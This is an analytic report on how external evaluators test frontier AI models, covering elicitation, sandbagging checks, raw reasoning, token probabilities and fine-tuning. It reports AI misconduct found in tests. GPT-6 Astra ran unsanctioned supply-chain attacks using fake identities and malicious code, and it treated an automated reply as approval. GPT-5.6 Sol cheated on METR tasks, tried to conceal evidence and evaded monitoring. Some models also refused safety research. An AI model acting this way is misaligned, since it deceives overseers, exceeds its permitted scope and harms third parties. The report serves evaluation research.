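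Time limits can also make a model look less capable than it is, even with its safeguards removed. In AISI's December test, models had to take control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

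AISI described the results as minimum capabilities and said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. But they are a minimum only for Zero Energy, the simulated network, and the same model might do worse against a well-defended company. A router misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, no security team was watching for them, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections. Help Net Security also noted that few real organisations have a network without cloud services.

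OpenAI's August report says that OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but later says that the evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities" because other prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. The second description is accurate, because maximum effort gives the highest score available from that one setting but doesn't cover the other ways of improving performance.

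### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals doesn't rule this out, because a model can accept a task and then give a wrong answer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to behave this way. The findings are evidence that Astra can sandbag, but they don't show that it does so unprompted.

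Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of four versions: two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model had considered these. It also gave a general score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score was at least 3 out of 10. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic "found no instances of explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6".

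If the grader catches every case, finding none in 1,000 samples would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it catches only half, the limit rises to about 0.6%. The sample also mixed four versions. If a quarter of it came from the helpful-only snapshot, the limit for that snapshot would be about 1.2%, even with a grader that catches every case. A rate of 1.2% could still matter if the cases were concentrated in a few important tests.

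The focus on explicit sandbagging is a more serious limitation. Anthropic acknowledged that an assessment like this could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions in its reasoning. It also manually checked cases where scores had dropped a lot between earlier and later checkpoints, and thezvi reports that it found nothing worrying. That check could catch a model that began underperforming during training, but not one that had underperformed from the start.

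thezvi thinks it unwise to count on a model announcing in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. He suggests comparing dangerous skills with related harmless ones, because a model would have to fake a consistent pattern across all of them. On those grounds he was suspicious of the biology results for Opus 4.6: it scored 60% on a creative biology test, up from 52% for Opus 4.5, while he saw less progress than he expected on the dangerous tests. This is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of sandbagging, since the dangerous tests may simply have been harder or have needed different skills.

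### Capability without propensity

Helpful-only models are a poor guide to propensity because the developer has changed the tendencies a tester would want to measure. If a helpful-only model agrees to write malware, its agreement reflects what its training rewarded, so a tester can't infer from it whether the released model would agree. The two models can differ in more than refusals, because the safety training that teaches a model to refuse may also teach it to respect the limits of a task or to ask before doing something risky.

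In an alignment test, AISI checked whether an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research or decline to help with it. According to AISI's summary in Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also refused safety research more often than the same tasks presented as general research. A helpful-only variant, trained never to refuse, would probably have refused almost none of the tasks, and AISI would have missed both the improvement and the remaining problem.

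With the classifiers off and the weights unchanged, testers can study the model's own tendencies, but these still depend on its settings. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when it could reason less. OpenAI measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings, since most people use those, and capability at the highest. Combining the two results would not describe the model as anyone uses it at a single setting.

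### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* on 28 September 2026. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on instead of attacking the target directly. AISI tested Astra before its release, with its cyber classifiers switched off, inside a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task:

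| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

In these simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It asked permission before many of its attacks and received an automated reply telling it to decide for itself. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked permission. AISI then reworded the task to limit it to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

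The gap between Astra and Sol is probably too large to be chance. If AISI ran both models the same number of times, the two percentages imply at least 48 runs each. With 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3, a difference that would be rare between models equally inclined and equally able to complete them.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from propensity, because a model has to both attempt an attack and succeed in order to complete one. If Sol attempted an attack in 20% of runs and succeeded in about a third of those, it would complete one in roughly 6% of runs. If Astra attempted one in 30% and nearly always succeeded, it would complete one in about 29%. Astra would then complete attacks more than four times as often as Sol while attempting them only one and a half times as often. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in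 general more often than the older models, so greater skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool Codex, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two results could both be right, because a model can behave better on average but worse in security tests. Most coding work gives it little reason to attack anyone, while a security test gives it an attacker's goal and tools. OpenAI's result is therefore more relevant to someone using Astra to tidy a codebase, and AISI's is more relevant to someone using it for security testing.

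AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt. There is some evidence that Opus 4.6 behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some forms of misbehaviour became modestly more common. That finding may not apply to Astra, and AISI said only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

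A customer could not have made these observations. Astra had no public endpoint before the release, and afterwards the classifiers would have been on. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so a customer running the same simulation would probably have seen tasks stop partway. They couldn't have told whether Astra would have completed the attack or stopped on its own, so they couldn't have calculated a rate.

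AISI's result doesn't show how often customers will meet such an attack. Estimating that would mean multiplying Astra's rate by the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. If, hypothetically, 1 attack in 50 got through, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 0.6% of runs like AISI's. Finding the real share would require testing the same tasks with the safeguards on.

### The same test with safeguards on and off

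Few published tests compare a helpful-only model with the released version, and the clearest ones don't give a number for both. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version remained "well below the capability needed", and the fully trained model refused. This suggests that someone who got around the refusal wouldn't gain much for now. In SecureBio's DNA-screening task, the released model also refused, but the helpful-only version set a new high score, so a way around the refusal would matter much more.

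Testing only the released model and a helpful-only version doesn't show how much each safeguard lowers the model's score. To find out, a tester could also run the released model with its classifiers off. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with every safeguard on and fallback disabled, 50% with the classifiers off, and 70% as a helpful-only variant. The classifiers account for 30 points of the 50-point gap, and the other 20 come from refusal training and any other differences between the two sets of weights.

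Testing both models on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help with that last uncertainty. If the released model solved 80% of ordinary programming tasks and the helpful-only variant 74%, the variant would appear somewhat weaker in general, and its 70% on the hacking tasks would probably understate what the released model could do without refusals. If both solved 80%, the tester could be more confident that the 20 points came from refusals. The tester would have to use the same prompts, tools and time limits throughout, since the kernel test shows that a new scaffold alone can double a result.

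For Zero Energy, AISI has published only results from tests without safeguards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk cyber work. Those protections may well stop most attempts, but OpenAI's reply included no success rate for the public version on the same network.

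## What hidden reasoning and token probabilities would show a tester

A tester who has the right version of a model, with the right safeguards off, may still see only its final answers. Developers can also show testers the full reasoning behind each answer and the probabilities with which the model chose its words, though ordinary customers get little of either.

### What the public endpoint returns

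OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, customers can ask for a summary, though they may have to verify their organisation first. The response also gives the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI charges for as output. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can read only 14% of the output they pay for. Customers can also get the reasoning in encrypted form, which they can't read, and send it back with their next request so that the model can continue from it.

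OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries of reasoning "for safety". Raw reasoning is available from its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass that reasoning on to users.

Customers have more control over how much the model reasons. OpenAI offers up to six effort levels, depending on the model, and GPT-5.5 uses "medium" unless the customer changes it. A tester who keeps the default may underestimate what the model can do. A low cap on output causes a similar problem, because the model can use all its tokens on reasoning and return no answer. OpenAI marks such a response as incomplete, but a scoring script that ignores this status would count it as wrong. OpenAI suggests that new users reserve at least 25,000 tokens.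 Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many developers' models, has an example that uses the same effort and summary settings with GPT-6 Astra.

Token probabilities and sampling settings have been harder to get. In August 2025, Microsoft listed both as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud. The unsupported settings included temperature, which controls how random the output is. This may have changed since.

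Anthropic has also restricted what customers can do with Claude's reasoning. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that customers can adjust how much effort Opus 5.5 puts into reasoning but can't switch it off. API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 also can't edit the model's earlier context, a restriction Anthropic calls preserved thinking. The experiments that testers with ordinary accounts can run on the model may therefore depend on when they signed up.

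### What the full reasoning adds

If a model gets a virology question wrong, its raw reasoning might show whether it tried and failed or found the right answer and decided to withhold it. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, and only a failed attempt is evidence that the model can't do the task.

A summary of the model's reasoning may mention a decision to hold back, but the tester has to trust the summariser to include it, because a few sentences can't cover everything in a chain of thought that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The token count is a rough clue to effort. If a model uses 150 tokens on a question that usually takes it 5,000, it may not have tried, although it may also have been confidently wrong.

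Raw reasoning also helps testers find cheating, where a model gets a task marked as solved without solving it. An agent's command log may already show that it opened a file containing the answers. The reasoning can show whether the agent was looking for that file or found it by accident, and whether it recognized that the task forbade using it.

A model's reasoning may also reveal that it thinks it is in a test. AISI knew that GPT-6 Astra had recognised some replies as automated because Astra said so in its reasoning. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. Sol may have been worse at noticing tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so. METR observed "substantial situational awareness"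 in the same model, which is compatible with Apollo's finding because Sol could mention tests less than GPT-5.5 and still mention them often.

Reasoning is also less informative if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

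### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far this kind of access can take a tester. METR received:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide to setting up the software that OpenAI's coding tool Codex puts around the model
- updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's key claims on risk

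METR doesn't define "railfree". The name suggests a version without guardrails, which could mean that OpenAI removed the filters, the refusal training or both. Nearly all of this is still black-box access in the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

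Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

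METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three methods have problems. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts works only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample, the same assumption testers make when they drop refused questions. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

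A time horizon is very sensitive to results on long tasks. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If it solves 60% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is 16 hours. If it solves 80% of them, its time horizon is 64 hours. Changing the judgement on one in five eight-hour attempts from failure to success would therefore quadruple the time horizon. There are also few long tasks to check the estimate against. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or more.

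METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies heavily on the developer's own results, which an outside test is supposed to check.

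More access of the same kind probably wouldn't have given METR a firm number for Sol. The raw reasoning could help METR recognise cheating, but METR couldn't use it to work out what Sol would have scored without cheating. The railfree version removed refusals, which are probably rare on ordinary software tasks. METR needed more long tasks and test environments that were harder to exploit. It also thought that prompts and task wording could affect how much a model cheats, so clearer rules might have helped.

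An earlier result supports this. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is under five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom with METR's standard method, and almost 900 times if METR discards the cheating attempts. Sol's range is wider partly because Sol was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

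METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It argued that if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This inference is fairly weak, because a model that hides its intentions well would leave much less to find, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR partly accepts this, saying it might worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved. It adds that a normal pre-release evaluation can't rule out that models are learning to evade monitoring, because ruling that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

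### Testing Claude Opus 5.5 and studying Anthropic itself

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its test of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had been able to edit the summary's text. METR tested the model's capabilities through an API for 10 business days, using five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment.

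It is hard to compare how much access METR had in the two evaluations. For Sol, METR lists the versions and raw reasoning it could see, but not how long it had access. For Opus 5.5, METR states how long it had access but describes that access as "API access", which could mean either an ordinary endpoint or the kind of access it had to Sol.

The Opus 5.5 evaluation reached a clearer conclusion, mainly because METR asked a broader question. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump. On long tasks, it also saw weaknesses that a human expert would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A few hard tasks can support this kind of judgement without an exact score, because the model only has to fall clearly short. Such tasks would be less useful for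 a model close to the threshold.

For a separate study, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic as a company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but called this very uncertain and said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the measurements that only Anthropic had could be interpreted in several ways. For example, the index behind the estimate uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

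The access was still valuable, because no outsider could have estimated this from the released models alone. It also let METR look for the cause of the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

### What token probabilities add

With token probabilities, a tester needs to ask a multiple-choice question only once to learn how likely the model is to choose the correct letter.

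The benefit can be calculated. Suppose a test has *n* questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the model has a probability *p* of answering each one correctly, which varies from question to question. If the tester asks each question *K* times and averages the results, the variance of the average is:

variance = (Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *K*) / *n*

Var(*p*) is how much *p* varies between questions, which matters because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the average variance of a single answer, which arises because the model can get the same question right one time and wrong the next. Asking the same questions again reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both.

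If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(*p*) is 1/12 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 1/6. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then as follows for 100 questions:

| Method | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer per question | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 4 answers per question | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 10 answers per question | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| *p* read from token probabilities | 100 | 2.9 points |

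A hundred requests with token probabilities give a more precise result than 1,000 without them. The tester would need 300 questions to reach an error of 2.9 points with one answer per question. The remaining error comes from the choice of questions, so no information about the model's answers can remove it.

Probabilities help even more when a tester compares two checkpoints on the same questions, because the choice of questions affects both in much the same way. If both checkpoints had the same *p* on every question, comparing one answer per question from each would still give a standard error of 5.8 points, while the probabilities would show that there was no difference.

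Knowing *p* helps much less when the model is nearly certain of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. If *p* is 95% on half the questions and 5% on the other half, knowing it reduces the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.5 points.

Token probabilities can also show whether a model that refuses a question could have answered it correctly. Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question and assigns 90% to the first word of a refusal, 8% to the correct letter and 2% to the wrong letters. A tester who asks once and sees only the text will probably get a refusal and learn nothing about whether the model can answer correctly. The probabilities suggest that when the model does answer, it is right four times out of five. This works only if the refusal comes from the model and not from an input classifier.

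All of these examples assume that the model answers immediately. When it reasons first, the probability of the correct letter depends on the reasoning it has just written, which has usually settled the answer by then. Suppose 60% of a model's possible lines of reasoning give the correct letter a probability of 98%, and the other 40% give it 2%. The model is right about 60% of the time overall, but a tester who reads the final probability once will see either 98% or 2%. Reading that probability instead of marking the answer right or wrong removes only about 8% of the variance for that question. The tester still has to run the model many times to find out how often its reasoning leads to the correct letter.

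Turning reasoning off would avoid this, but the test would then measure a weaker setting, and Opus 5.5 doesn't allow it. Token probabilities are even harder to use on agent tasks, because an agent can succeed by many different routes and its success also depends on what the computer returns after each command, which the probabilities don't cover. Charnock and colleagues suggested that token probabilities can partly make up for a short test. That is true for short questions, but they would have done little to improve METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon.

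### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued that outside evaluators also need to see inside the models. Its paper, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, is mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour. A model that can do this and deceive people may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Reading its reasoning will reveal this only if the model writes down that it has recognised the test.

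Apollo's best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited o3's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Together, these results are good evidence that o3's thoughts about being tested caused some of its good behaviour. Ordinary customers couldn't run this experiment because OpenAI doesn't let them read or edit the reasoning.

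Other evidence suggests that models often notice tests without saying so. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes (simple detectors trained to recognise a concept in a model's activations) and a tool that translates activations into text. It found that the model was aware of being evaluated but didn't say so in 6.5% of cases, and said so in only 0.8%. In later work with a similar translation method, Anthropic found signs of unexpressed awareness 16% of the time.

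Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box test. This goes further than the evidence. A probe may respond to anything that looks artificial, and a model may recognise a test without acting any differently. The o3 experiment shows a large effect, but only for one model and one kind of behaviour. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a model whose written reasoning shows no test awareness may still behave differently outside tests.

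Apollo asks developers to give evaluators:

- raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards
- the model's activations
- versions in which the developer has suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, if the developer uses these internally
- the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well

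Developers' main objections concern copying and trade secrets. A competitor can train its own model on another model's output (distillation), and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic says preserved thinking makes such copying harder. It also made cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

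Deeper access also creates a risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, support such access but warn that attackers, including states, could use remote evaluations to steal a model or confidential data. They describe an intermediate arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights.

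These are good reasons not to give raw reasoning or activations to every customer, but weaker reasons to refuse a few vetted testers, since OpenAI gave Sol's raw reasoning to METR under a confidentiality agreement. On security, Apollo says only that it expects sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, and it leaves the details to the research community. Its request for versions with test awareness suppressed may be the easiest to meet. The developer could make the internal changes itself and return only text, so the tester could compare the model's behaviour with and without the changes without seeing the activations.

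## Fine-tuning a closed model through a public API

Raw reasoning and token probabilities show a tester more of what a model is doing. Fine-tuning lets the tester change the model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want to see.

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to ARC Evals (now METR), which could not fine-tune them and didn't get the final version. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that ARC Evals would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's "risky emergent capabilities". METR later quoted this passage when explaining that its GPT-4 work had been an informal pilot and not an audit.

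Some developers also sell fine-tuning to ordinary customers, so a tester may be able to get it without a special arrangement.

### How the service works

The process in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, is typical of such services:

1. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50.
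2. The customer starts a job by choosing a base model, a training file and a training method.
3. OpenAI screens the examples automatically.
4. OpenAI trains the model on its own servers, which takes minutes or hours. A small sample job in the guide took about 15 minutes.
5. OpenAI tests the trained model for unsafe answers in categories such as violence. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category and blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail.
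6. The customer receives a private model name and sends requests to it through the usual endpoint.

The default method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely. OpenAI has also offered training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts each task several times and a grader designed by the customer scores the attempts.

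Customers can adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the examples and the size of each change to the weights. They can't write their own training objective beyond the methods the API offers, and they can't start from an earlier checkpoint or a helpful-only variant. They also can't inspect what changed in the weights or tell which filters still screen the fine-tuned model's answers.

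Screening also makes dangerous capabilities harder to test, because the provider is most likely to reject the training examples most likely to bring them out. The tester then has to train on harmless substitutes, and a low score may only mean that the substitutes were poor.

Providers don't always explain why they reject a training file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file for GPT-4.1 mini as unsafe, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and a moderation model had flagged nothing in it. Microsoft gave customers of its Azure cloud somewhat more information in March 2025. If it found harmful content above a set severity in the training data, it stopped the job, named the categories of harm and charged nothing. It also tested the finished model before the customer could deploy it.

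Researchers have found that fine-tuning through an API can weaken a model's trained refusals despite these checks. Che and colleagues, whose work is described below, cite several of these researchers.

### Which models outsiders can fine-tune

OpenAI's strongest models are not available for fine-tuning. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed the GPT-4.1 family for training on text, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. All of these models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the list had no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model.

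OpenAI is also closing the service and gave no reason in its announcement. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It plans to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models shut down with their base models, and OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to shut down on 14 January. A tester who trained GPT-4.1 just before the deadline would have about a week to test the result.

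A new testing organisation therefore can't use OpenAI's service, and an established customer can use it only to study old models. Those studies can still show how well an elicitation method works, but they provide little evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do after the same training.

Special access doesn't necessarily include fine-tuning. AISI asked for a fine-tuning API in 2024, but METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't include one. Charnock and colleagues accept that what testers learn from fine-tuning could help attackers if it leaked, but think developers can manage the risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and restricted interfaces.

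### Why fine-tuning can find more than prompting

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the tester has to find wording that brings out an ability. With fine-tuning, the tester supplies examples of the desired result, and the training process finds changes to the weights that produce it. A training file can also hold far more examples than a single prompt. Because training changes how the model behaves by default, the tester doesn't have to steer it through every step of a long task.

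It is hard to check whether this has brought out everything a model can do, since nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got round the problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained each model on two kinds of example:

- problem → answer from a much weaker model
- password + problem + password → answer from a strong model

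The trained model did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then fine-tuned it without the password and compared its new score with the one it had reached with the password.

The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tests covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in code. On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

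Fine-tuning failed or fell short in several situations:

- **Weak examples.** When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own true level, however many examples it got. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude model's answers, which weakens the conclusions from that test.
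- **Examples the model couldn't imitate well.** On faults in code, even good reference explanations left a large gap. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had originally imitated closed it.
- **No successes to reward.** Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to build on. The locked model's imitation of a weaker model was so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced any, and learning was poor. A model locked to produce random text recovered nothing.

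The last failure matters for sandbagging, because if a model always gives wrong answers on purpose, the training process has nothing to reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that a model with a 0% success rate can't improve through this method. If the score stays at zero, the tester doesn't know whether the model lacks the ability or has it but never shows it.

These artificial locks may also be easier to undo than natural ones. In a toy task, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards. A real model might hide an ability for more complicated reasons than a missing password. Greenblatt and colleagues also didn't study developers who deliberately make their models resist fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on password-locked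 models and evaluates elicitation techniques.

### Fine-tuning models that have "unlearned" something

A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They made or obtained 65 versions of the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight methods of unlearning hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning and direct changes to the model's internal activity.

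The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and three of the unlearned ones. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Version | No attack | Best prompt-based method | Best tampering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

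A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that Representation Rerouting had worked, although most of the knowledge was still recoverable. Tamper Attack Resistance held up much better, but it damaged the model so badly that it often had difficulty producing fluent text, so the method is much less useful to a developer who wants to sell the model.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best of the five prompt-based methods. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt-based attack that UK AISI had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions, and the attack did better on the other five. A score after fine-tuning is usually a more cautious estimate than a score from prompting, but it isn't an upper limit.

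All 65 versions came from one small model, so their results are not independent. Che and colleagues also had the weights and no screening to pass, so a customer using an API might recover less. The later *TamperBench* (2026) combines tampering methods and defences in one toolkit that measures both harmful compliance and general ability after tampering.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have had the ability all along or may have learned it from the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. A model that translates well when told to act as a professional translator already had the ability, but if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, the prompt may have supplied it.

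Testers can use a few controls to tell whether fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. They can test the model on tasks that were not in the training file, including some on topics the file never covered. They can fine-tune another copy on examples that show how to lay out an answer but contain no relevant knowledge. They can also fine-tune a weaker model that probably lacks the ability on the full training file. If the weaker model improves by as much, the file is probably teaching the skill.

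In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester wants to know how well a closed model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The full training file contains worked solutions about cell culture. The format-only file has the same layout but covers mistakes in cooking recipes. Each score comes from 500 held-out questions.

| Training | Closed model, cell culture | Closed model, new topics | Weaker model, cell culture |
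|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Format only | 52% | 51% | 24% |
| Full solutions | 64% | 53% | 35% |

Fine-tuning on the full solutions raised the closed model's cell culture score by 34 points. The cooking recipes account for 22 of those points, and they couldn't have taught the model anything about cell culture. The model could probably already find many of the mistakes but had been answering in the wrong form or stopping too early.

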